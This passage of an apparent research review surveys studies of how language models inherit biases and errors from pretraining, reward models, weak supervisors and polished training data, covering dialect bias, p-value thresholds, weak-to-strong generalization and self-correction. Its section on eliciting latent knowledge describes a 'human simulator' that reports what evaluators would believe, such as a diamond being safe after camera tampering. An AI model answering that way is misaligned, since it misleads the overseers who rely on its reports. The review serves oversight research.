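The reward may also depend on pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3. They had each reward model score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already compiled lists of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

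Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words, in both the chat-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. To see whether the difference between the families was major or minor, Christian and colleagues used the formula behind direct preference optimisation, which treats the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward.

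In practice, this ratio is most extreme for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9. For a word that goes from 10% to 60%, it is only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The junk token now scores about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the ordinary word 0.63. Across the vocabulary that the two chat models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

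The preference data could still explain these results, since the developers of the ten reward models did not all use the same data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. With the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without closing.

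They also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, still differed from the Llama one after the largest training run. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

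The base models in these experiments were chat versions, so the starting gap could partly come from earlier tuning by Google and Meta. The pretrained versions' probabilities make it unlikely that this tuning created the whole gap. The one-word test may also exaggerate how much pretraining matters for ordinary answers. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so a reward model has to extrapolate, and its base model influences how. Raters should have more influence over features that thousands of comparisons test directly, such as length.

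Two reward models trained on the same people's preferences can still reward different values. For the four tests of inheritance, a biased reward model is therefore weak evidence of biased raters.

### Dialect and race

Preference data could fail to remove racial bias that a model learned in pretraining. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on a benchmark in mainstream American English and on a machine translation of it into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 were less accurate on the translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN away when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

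The reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than their translations into African American Language, even when the user had written in that dialect. But the translation software may have introduced mistakes that justified lower scores. On posts that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The evidence that the models are less accurate on African American Language is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower, though the accuracy finding also assumes that translation didn't change which answer was better.

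*Rejected Dialects* suggests that reward models are less accurate on African American Language partly because the dialect is scarce in preference data. That would be a gap in the data rather than a prejudice among raters. The study did not retrain a reward model on more of the dialect, so pretraining remains an equally plausible source.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did carry out preference training and measured bias before and after it. They used a test that never mentions race. The prompt quotes a tweet, either in African American Language or in standard English, and continues "He is". The researchers then compare how likely the model is to continue with each of a list of character traits:

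$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American Language})}{P(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference to trait $t$, and a score of 0.69 means the trait is about twice as likely after text in African American Language. The score measures covert bias. To measure overt bias, the prompt names a racial group instead.

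The base version of Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American Language, and neutral traits with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons using three methods, direct preference optimisation, ORPO and RLOO. None of the methods changed this covert pattern much, and in some cases training strengthened the bias. Overt bias changed more easily. The broad covert pattern also remained with two other preference datasets and with three times as much training.

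Mistral 7B started with a different pattern of covert bias and largely kept it after training on the same Anthropic comparisons. So the bias depended on the base model, as in cross-tuning, but this time the training used preference data. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training, which is part of standard recipes, made Llama's associations even harder to shift.

These results don't show that the raters were free of racial bias. They were judging helpfulness and safety, and few of their choices probably depended on a speaker's dialect. If the reward neither favors nor penalizes a bias, the theory predicts that training will leave it roughly where it was. Barnhart and colleagues also trained with LoRA, so full training might have moved the associations further. Meta tuned its own chat version of Llama 3 much more extensively, and that model had a flatter pattern, but it now linked most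 traits with standard English.

Some social biases are similar across reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. Ranking the groups by how closely their opinions matched each model's gave similar orders across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education. Similar pretraining text could produce this pattern, but so could similar preference data, and comparing finished reward models can't show which did.

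### The 0.05 threshold

Some errors are common mainly among experts, which gives a clue to where a model learned them. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, scientists call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost identical evidence, yet many researchers treat the first as showing an effect and the second as showing none.

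*Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. In one scenario, 52% of patients recover with Drug A and 44% with Drug B. The model must say which drug gives a new patient the better chance of recovery, or that the data are not enough to tell. If neither drug was favoured beforehand, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. A second question asks which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose Drug A.

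| | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

The cautious answer that the data cannot settle the prediction is defensible, but it would be just as appropriate at a p-value of 0.049. Reminding the models of the American Statistical Association's warning against significance thresholds did not reliably help, and it made some of them worse. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, did best without the reminder.

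OpenAI's o3-mini was the newest model in the study and the only reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the advice question, its answers depended more on the threshold than those of any older OpenAI model. A third question asked only which of two groups in a study had lived longer on average, and the prompt gave the averages as 8.2 and 7.5 months. With a p-value of 0.101, o3-mini answered correctly 15 times out of 100, while every other OpenAI model except the oldest was correct every time. These results come from one small model from January 2025, so they are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

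McShane attributes the error to human-written text. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), he speculates that newer models make it more often because they imitate people better. An equally possible explanation is that a chain of thought gives a model more chances to recall the textbook rule and apply it too rigidly.

Pretraining is a likely source because the 0.05 convention appears throughout the scientific literature, while a rater without statistical training has no reason to care about it. But companies also hire expert raters, who may well prefer answers that follow the convention. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* covers only finished chat models, not their base versions, so it can't rule out that these raters contributed.

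### Separating the two sources

To separate raters from pretraining, researchers could train different base models on the same raters' comparisons, and the same base model on comparisons from different raters. The rater groups would have to differ in the bias under study. The base model and any supervised fine-tuning determine the starting odds of a biased answer. If every biased answer earns the same extra reward $\Delta$, preference training multiplies those odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose one model starts at 20% and another at 40%. One group of raters is neutral ($\Delta = 0$), and the other favours the biased answer enough to produce a gap of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the four trained models would give biased answers this often:

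| | Model starting at 20% | Model starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral raters | 20% | 40% |
| Biased raters | 40% | 64% |

If raters added nothing, the two rows would be the same. Here both sources matter about equally, but the balance depends on how strongly the models are optimised. Under heavier optimisation, at $\beta = 0.1$, the biased raters would push the two models to 97% and 99%, and the difference between the starting models would almost disappear. The same bias can therefore seem to come from pretraining when optimisation is light and from the raters when it is heavy. This kind of experiment would be especially useful for studying typicality bias, where raters prefer the answers that pretraining already makes more likely.

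None of the experiments above used two groups of raters known to differ in the bias. Barnhart and colleagues came closest to the full design. They varied both the base model and the preference dataset, but did not choose the datasets based on their raters' racial attitudes. The findings of Christian and colleagues complicate the design further, because if each language model has a reward model built from its own base, swapping the base changes both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $r$. Researchers would have to vary the reward model's base separately. With two options for each of the three factors, that means eight training runs, before any repeats with different random seeds.

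## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Researchers who study human raters rarely know exactly which judgements are wrong, so they can't count how many of the mistakes a model has copied. They can avoid this problem by replacing the raters with a small language model and giving it questions whose answers are known. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They mainly wanted to learn how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, but the design also measures how far a model inherits its supervisor's errors.

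### A small model in place of the raters

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Each experiment involved three models.

1. Supervisor: a small model learned from the correct answers to half of the questions, then labelled the other half.
2. Student: a larger model learned from those labels, including the wrong ones.
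3. Ceiling: another copy of the larger model learned from correct answers.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that does no better than its supervisor and 1 for one that does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment on photographs, an old image classifier labelled 56.6% of the pictures correctly. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after learning from those labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

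Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the student was only slightly larger |
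| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers raters preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task is the closest to preference training, because the student is a reward model. It also had the weakest recovery, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why. First training the student on the text of the answers, without the raters' choices, raised its PGR by 10 to 20 points.

For this task, the human raters' choices counted as the correct labels. A student with a PGR of 1 would predict those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, and would probably share the raters' biases. The task can therefore show that a student avoids errors made by a small model, but not those made by people.

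### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on new questions. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees on 85 must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's mistakes.

In the experiments, students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they did copy some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

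Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that point requires the correct answers, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have.

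Burns and colleagues therefore tried to make the student rely more on its own judgement. They added a second term to the training objective, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is $f(x)$ rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ penalises the student for departing from the target, which is the second argument. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

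Using both terms is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 83%, so the student can keep its answer.

The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels.

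The method helped little, or did slight harm, when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. It sets the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch become "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but not open-ended ones. It works only if the student's judgement is better than the supervisor's. If both models had learned the same misconception from pretraining text, the extra term would strengthen it.

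### Scattered errors and simple rules

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can affect a student very differently. Suppose one mislabels a random 20% of questions. Most labels in any group of similar questions are still right, so the student predicts them best by learning the truth. If the other supervisor mislabels only the longest 20% of questions, the student predicts its labels best by learning the right answers to shorter questions and the wrong answers to the longest ones. This is again the difference between label noise and bias, except that here a bias does damage only if the student can learn it.

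Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that judged answers to science questions from a language model's internal activations. The supervisors could use only some of the activations and the students could use all of them, so a student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, and students trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When the researchers added random flips to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

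They also made copying as easy as possible on the language tasks by adding the supervisor's label to each question, for example "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

These experiments come close to the fourth test of inheritance. When the researchers changed only the pattern of errors, or how easily the student could predict it, and trained again, the student's behaviour changed. Burns and colleagues did not use the resulting reward models to train a chat model, so the experiments don't show how optimisation would affect the remaining errors.

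More labels do not necessarily solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a student trained on biased labels does not in general converge on the truth. Burns and colleagues likewise expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly. On this view, their students outperformed their supervisors partly because they trained on limited data for a short time.

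To outperform its supervisor, a student also needs knowledge that the supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75% because the two models know different things. It examined this explanation with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models are, the less new knowledge the student brings.

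### A supervisor that relies on the background

Image classifiers can make a more realistic kind of systematic error. If most photographs of water birds show water, a classifier may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors with this kind of flaw on four image datasets. Only 0–5% of the original training images broke the misleading pattern, for example by showing a water bird on land.

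When unusual images were a minority of the supervisor's training set, students still outperformed the supervisor on average if their own images had the same imbalance. The student's advantage shrank as the share of unusual images in its own set rose towards half. A likely reason is that the supervisor labels unusual images badly, so a balanced set contains more of its systematic mistakes. When the supervisor had learned from balanced images, a more balanced set helped the student.

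If the same holds for preference training, collecting more unusual prompts could make the model worse when raters are bad at judging responses to those prompts. But Liu and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of fixed pretrained networks, so a language model with all its layers trained might behave differently.

They also tested a remedy in which, after the first round of training, they retrained the student only on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less harshly. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, by an average of 4–12% depending on the dataset. With a biased supervisor and balanced images, this worked partly by discarding many of the unusual images, so the student avoided some of the bad labels rather than correcting them. *Trust Functions* (2026) develops a related method that learns when to trust the weak supervisor's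 labels.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If the pattern of errors matters this much, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for linear students, such as a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network. They write the supervisor's labels as $g = f + e$, where $f$ is the truth and $e$ is the error. The error has a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. In the simplest case, the mean squared errors are

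$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and none of $e_{\text{out}}$. It therefore outperforms its supervisor exactly when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is greater than $A$.

In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisor's error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for instance, if the supervisor's error had components of 4 and 1 and $A$ were 2. A student that filters out the larger component would then have an error of $2 + 1 = 3$, while one that filters out the smaller component would have an error of $2 + 4 = 6$, which is higher than its supervisor's.

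In a simulation with many supervisors, a supervisor's accuracy only roughly predicted how much a student would benefit. The rank correlation between accuracy and benefit was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

Comparing the supervisors with one another can't fully solve this, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not what the errors have in common. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabelled data and identical supervisor labels, but different correct answers. The student does better than the first supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without any correct labels, no method for telling the two situations apart can do better than a coin flip in whichever one it handles worse.

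A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose the best weighted mixture of supervisors. With $m$ supervisors, a developer needs to estimate at most $m - 1$ quantities that depend on the truth, however complex the student is. In simulations, the excess error from choosing an imperfect mixture was proportional to the number of unknown quantities, so doubling that number roughly doubled how many correct labels the developer needed.

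All the experiments in *Accuracy Is Not Value* use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. Their simplest case also seems to imply that larger models should inherit more errors, since they can represent more patterns. Burns and colleagues found the opposite. The two results are compatible if a large model trained briefly on limited data first learns patterns familiar from pretraining, which do not include the small supervisor's mistakes.

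### Predicting the truth or predicting people

The concern that a model might learn its supervisor's mistakes as well as the task predates these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. Its developers want it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases that people can judge from the video and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases, such as when a thief has tampered with the camera.

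Two kinds of model could learn to answer the training questions. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own predictions imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. But if someone has convincingly tampered with the camera, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

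If people make systematic mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits those labels better than the direct translator does. With 10,000 labels and 100 predictable mistakes, the simulator can match all 10,000, while the translator matches only 9,900. Random mistakes give the simulator no such advantage, because neither model can predict them. With perfect labels the two fit equally well, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this last case the more fundamental difficulty, because they see several ways to reduce labelling mistakes. For example, a second AI system could point out how a judgement might be wrong, and people could recheck the few labels that affect the model most.

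Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument as two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first says that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, any model that maximises its reward under every change of circumstances must give the answers the evaluator would believe, even when they are false. The second covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any of the models that do equally well in training, it may produce either an honest model or one that imitates the evaluator.

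The first theorem assumes a model that is perfect at earning the evaluator's approval, which real models are not. The second shows that imitation is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others that fit the labels equally well, and in the experiments by Burns and colleagues this tendency seems to have worked against imitation.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger models copied a small model's errors less, but they might copy human errors more, because they are better at predicting people. Pretraining gives a model far more practice at predicting what people will write, mistakes included, than at predicting the mistakes of a particular small language model. Burns and colleagues consider this a major difference between their experiments and human supervision, and warn that it may have made their results too optimistic.

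When the experimenters put the supervisor's answer in the question, the student gained almost nothing over its supervisor. That is an extreme case. Human errors are probably harder to predict than an answer printed in the prompt, so the effect in practice should be smaller. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which third graders would supervise a strong model. Researchers could then compare how many errors the model copies from the children with how many it copies from an equally inaccurate small model.

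## Failure to correct one's own mistakes

The student models in the weak-supervisor experiments repeated errors from their training labels. Chat models also fail to correct errors that they can recognise. Tsui (2025, revised 2026) found in *Self-Correction Bench* that models usually correct a mistake in a user's message but often leave the same mistake in their own answer. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and suspects that it comes partly from people's preference for polished answers.

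### The same error in two places

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 very easy questions with a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake
- 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had actually written

Tsui presented each error in two ways. In one condition, it followed the question in the user's message. In the other, it formed the beginning of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. Neither prompt asked the model to look for mistakes. The model passed if it ended up with the correct answer. The blind spot compares the two pass rates:

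$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On the easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own answer. Its blind spot was therefore $1 - 0.427/0.997 = 57.2\%$. The blind spot averaged 41.4% over all three sets. A model with a blind spot of 0 does equally well in both conditions, and a negative value means it does better on errors in its own answer.

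Dividing the gap by the score for errors in the user's message is meant to remove the effect of missing knowledge, but it can also make a modest gap look large. On the competition problems, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 38.2% for errors in the user's message and 8.0% for errors in its own answer. This 30-point gap is smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's 57-point gap on the easy questions, but it gives a larger blind spot (78.9%).

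Across 14 open models that answered without a long chain of thought, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer. For the last two rows, Tsui added a word after the error and let the model continue.

| | Easy questions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
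| Error in the model's answer, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in the model's answer, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small often returned an empty continuation, which counts as a failure. After a complete sentence such as "The answer is 3", a chat model would normally end its turn, so the score on the easy questions partly measures when a model stops writing. This matters less for the school problems, where the models had not yet given a final answer.

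### Adding "Wait"

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any retraining, and for some models the blind spot became negative. The models must therefore have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the mathematics problems.

"Wait" both signals doubt and keeps the model from ending its answer. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so these scores don't measure how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

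*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects for a related prompt, in which a user challenges an answer without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B had up to 1,024 tokens to respond, it corrected 43% of its wrong multiple-choice answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When it had at most 96 tokens, its accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it is right on a share $a$ of questions, corrects a share $k$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $c$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

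$$(1-a)\,k - a\,c$$

With $k = 0.43$, a model that starts at 70% accuracy benefits if it abandons fewer than about 18% of its right answers. At 90% accuracy, the limit is below 5%. Prompting a model to doubt every answer therefore becomes riskier as the model gets better.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and often began their continuation with a word such as "Wait". Users can switch Qwen3-14B's long chain of thought on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. When its own answer contained errors, it averaged 12.1% with the chain of thought off, 84.3% with it on, and 88.4% with it off but "Wait" added. The weights were the same each time, so the difference can't come from the knowledge stored in them.

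### Whose turn the error is in

Tsui examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to find out how the two conditions differ inside a model. Using the school mathematics problems, Tsui identified a direction in the activations tied to conversational role, meaning whether text belongs to the user or to the model. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction to see whether the models corrected more of the errors in their own answers.

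On the school problems, the shift raised Llama's score from 1.9% to 25.8%, which closed a little over a third of the gap to its score for errors in the user's message (65.2%). A shift of the same size in a random direction left the score at 1.9%, and one in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. At this strength, the direction worked significantly better than a random one in five of the six combinations of model and error set. The exception was Qwen on the easy questions, where its blind spot was already small. A stronger shift raised Qwen's score on the school problems from 19.0% to 60.8%, but the opposite shift also raised it, to 27.6%, so strong shifts have effects unrelated to role.

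In a later experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the role in which a claim appeared, without editing the model's activations. They put a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work, then repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant rise in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 60% of the time after a user's message repeated it. Adding "Wait" before the repeated claim did not consistently improve results further.

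Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, whoever appears to have made it. To test this with Qwen2.5 72B, Chen and colleagues set the repeated claim apart with brackets or tags but gave it no role label. They attribute part of the increase to this separation and part to the role. Each combination had only 30 problems.

Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections of the error, but models often reached the right answer without mentioning it. Their result shows that a claim's role affects whether a model points out a mistake, but it doesn't show a similar effect on final answers. Tsui scored final answers, so the two experiments support each other's finding that role matters but can't confirm how large the effect is.

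### A study that found self-correction everywhere

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found some self-correction in all seven models they tested, including five not sold as reasoning models. This seems to contradict Tsui's conclusion.

Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed a detail, such as making a carton of ice cream hold 20 servings when the problem said 15, and the original model continued the solution. Some models wrote "Let's correct this and recalculate", while others went back to the right number without mentioning the error.

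Silver and colleagues also found that most models usually failed to recover from an inserted error. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.4% without an inserted error and 43.1% with one, and Qwen2.5 72B fell from 95.1% to 41.8%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The other six models lost 61.6 percentage points on average.

On similar problems, Tsui's scores for errors in the model's own answer were 27.5% for the same Llama model and 58.0% for the same Qwen model. Neither study's figures are consistently higher, but the studies made different comparisons. Silver and colleagues compared each model's performance after an error with its performance when nothing had gone wrong, which shows that the models have some ability to recover. Tsui compared each model's performance on errors in its own answer with its performance on the same errors in a user's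 message, which shows that much of the ability goes unused. Silver and colleagues did not test errors in a user's message, so their experiment could not have revealed a blind spot.

The inserted errors also differ between the two studies. Many of those in Silver and colleagues' examples contradict a number in the problem, so the model can fix them by rereading the problem. The errors in Tsui's school problems also include faulty plans and calculations.

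### Inserted errors and real ones

In both studies, most of the errors were not the models' own. An inserted mistake may be easier to correct than one of the model's own because the model would have been unlikely to write it. But it can be harder if the surrounding text is in an unfamiliar style. The reasoning model QwQ recovered from the error on 66.4% of school problems when it had written the text before the error, but on only 24.0% when another model had written it.

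Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that ten models tended to rate the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. The effect was strongest when the models had actually produced the work, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it.

Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on real errors they had made. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. A blind spot can be measured only on this small share. The models didn't correct the rest even in a user's message, so lack of ability is the simpler explanation. Removing the blind spot completely would therefore fix at most about a tenth of these errors, though the share could be higher for larger models or easier questions.

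Lee's figure of 43% was much higher, but that test made correction easier. The user's challenge gave the model a hint that something was wrong, and on a question with four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time.

### Polished answers as a cause

Tsui attributes this failure to training data that contain few examples of a correction following an error. People who write demonstrations for chat models normally fix any mistakes before submitting their work, and raters, Tsui argues, prefer an answer without errors to one that makes a mistake and then repairs it. The model therefore learns to continue as if the text so far were right. Reinforcement learning on correct outcomes, by contrast, still rewards an answer that recovers from a mistake.

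To check the training data, Tsui counted sentences that begin with a correction word, such as "Wait", "However", "Hold on" or "Hmm". In five ordinary tuning datasets, the median answer contained none. One of these, OpenAssistant, came entirely from people. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. A third reasoning set, s1K-1.1, has only 1,000 traces, and its median was also zero.

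These counts fit the explanation but exaggerate the contrast. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so they would contain more of these words even if corrections were equally frequent per page. "However" and "But" also begin many sentences that are not corrections.

Changing the training data is a stronger test. Tsui found that fine-tuning on 5,306 traces containing corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot was also smaller in a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces than in the ordinary model. It was 2.4% rather than 86.4% on a task that involves tracking objects as they change places, and 23.3% rather than 46.6% on logic puzzles. But a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces also learns to reason at length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections.

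The ability to correct mistakes seems to come from pretraining. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models before any tuning. The researchers gave the models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait" and measured how often they still reached the right answer. Across six problem sets, the models corrected at least one inserted error in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and at least one of their own errors in 154 of 240. One success is a low bar, but accuracy on the inserted errors generally rose with more pretraining.

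"Wait" also made these untuned models more accurate on school problems with inserted errors. So even a base model that hasn't learned from any demonstrations or raters can fail to use its ability to correct errors. The study did not test the same models before and after tuning, so it doesn't establish whether polished demonstrations weaken self-correction or just fail to strengthen it.

### What the raters would have to prefer

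Tsui's fine-tuning experiment changed the demonstrations but not the raters' judgements, so in the solution for $\pi^*$ it is evidence about the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and not about the reward $r$. The explanation's claim about raters is an inference. No published study appears to have measured whether raters mark down answers for containing a visible correction.

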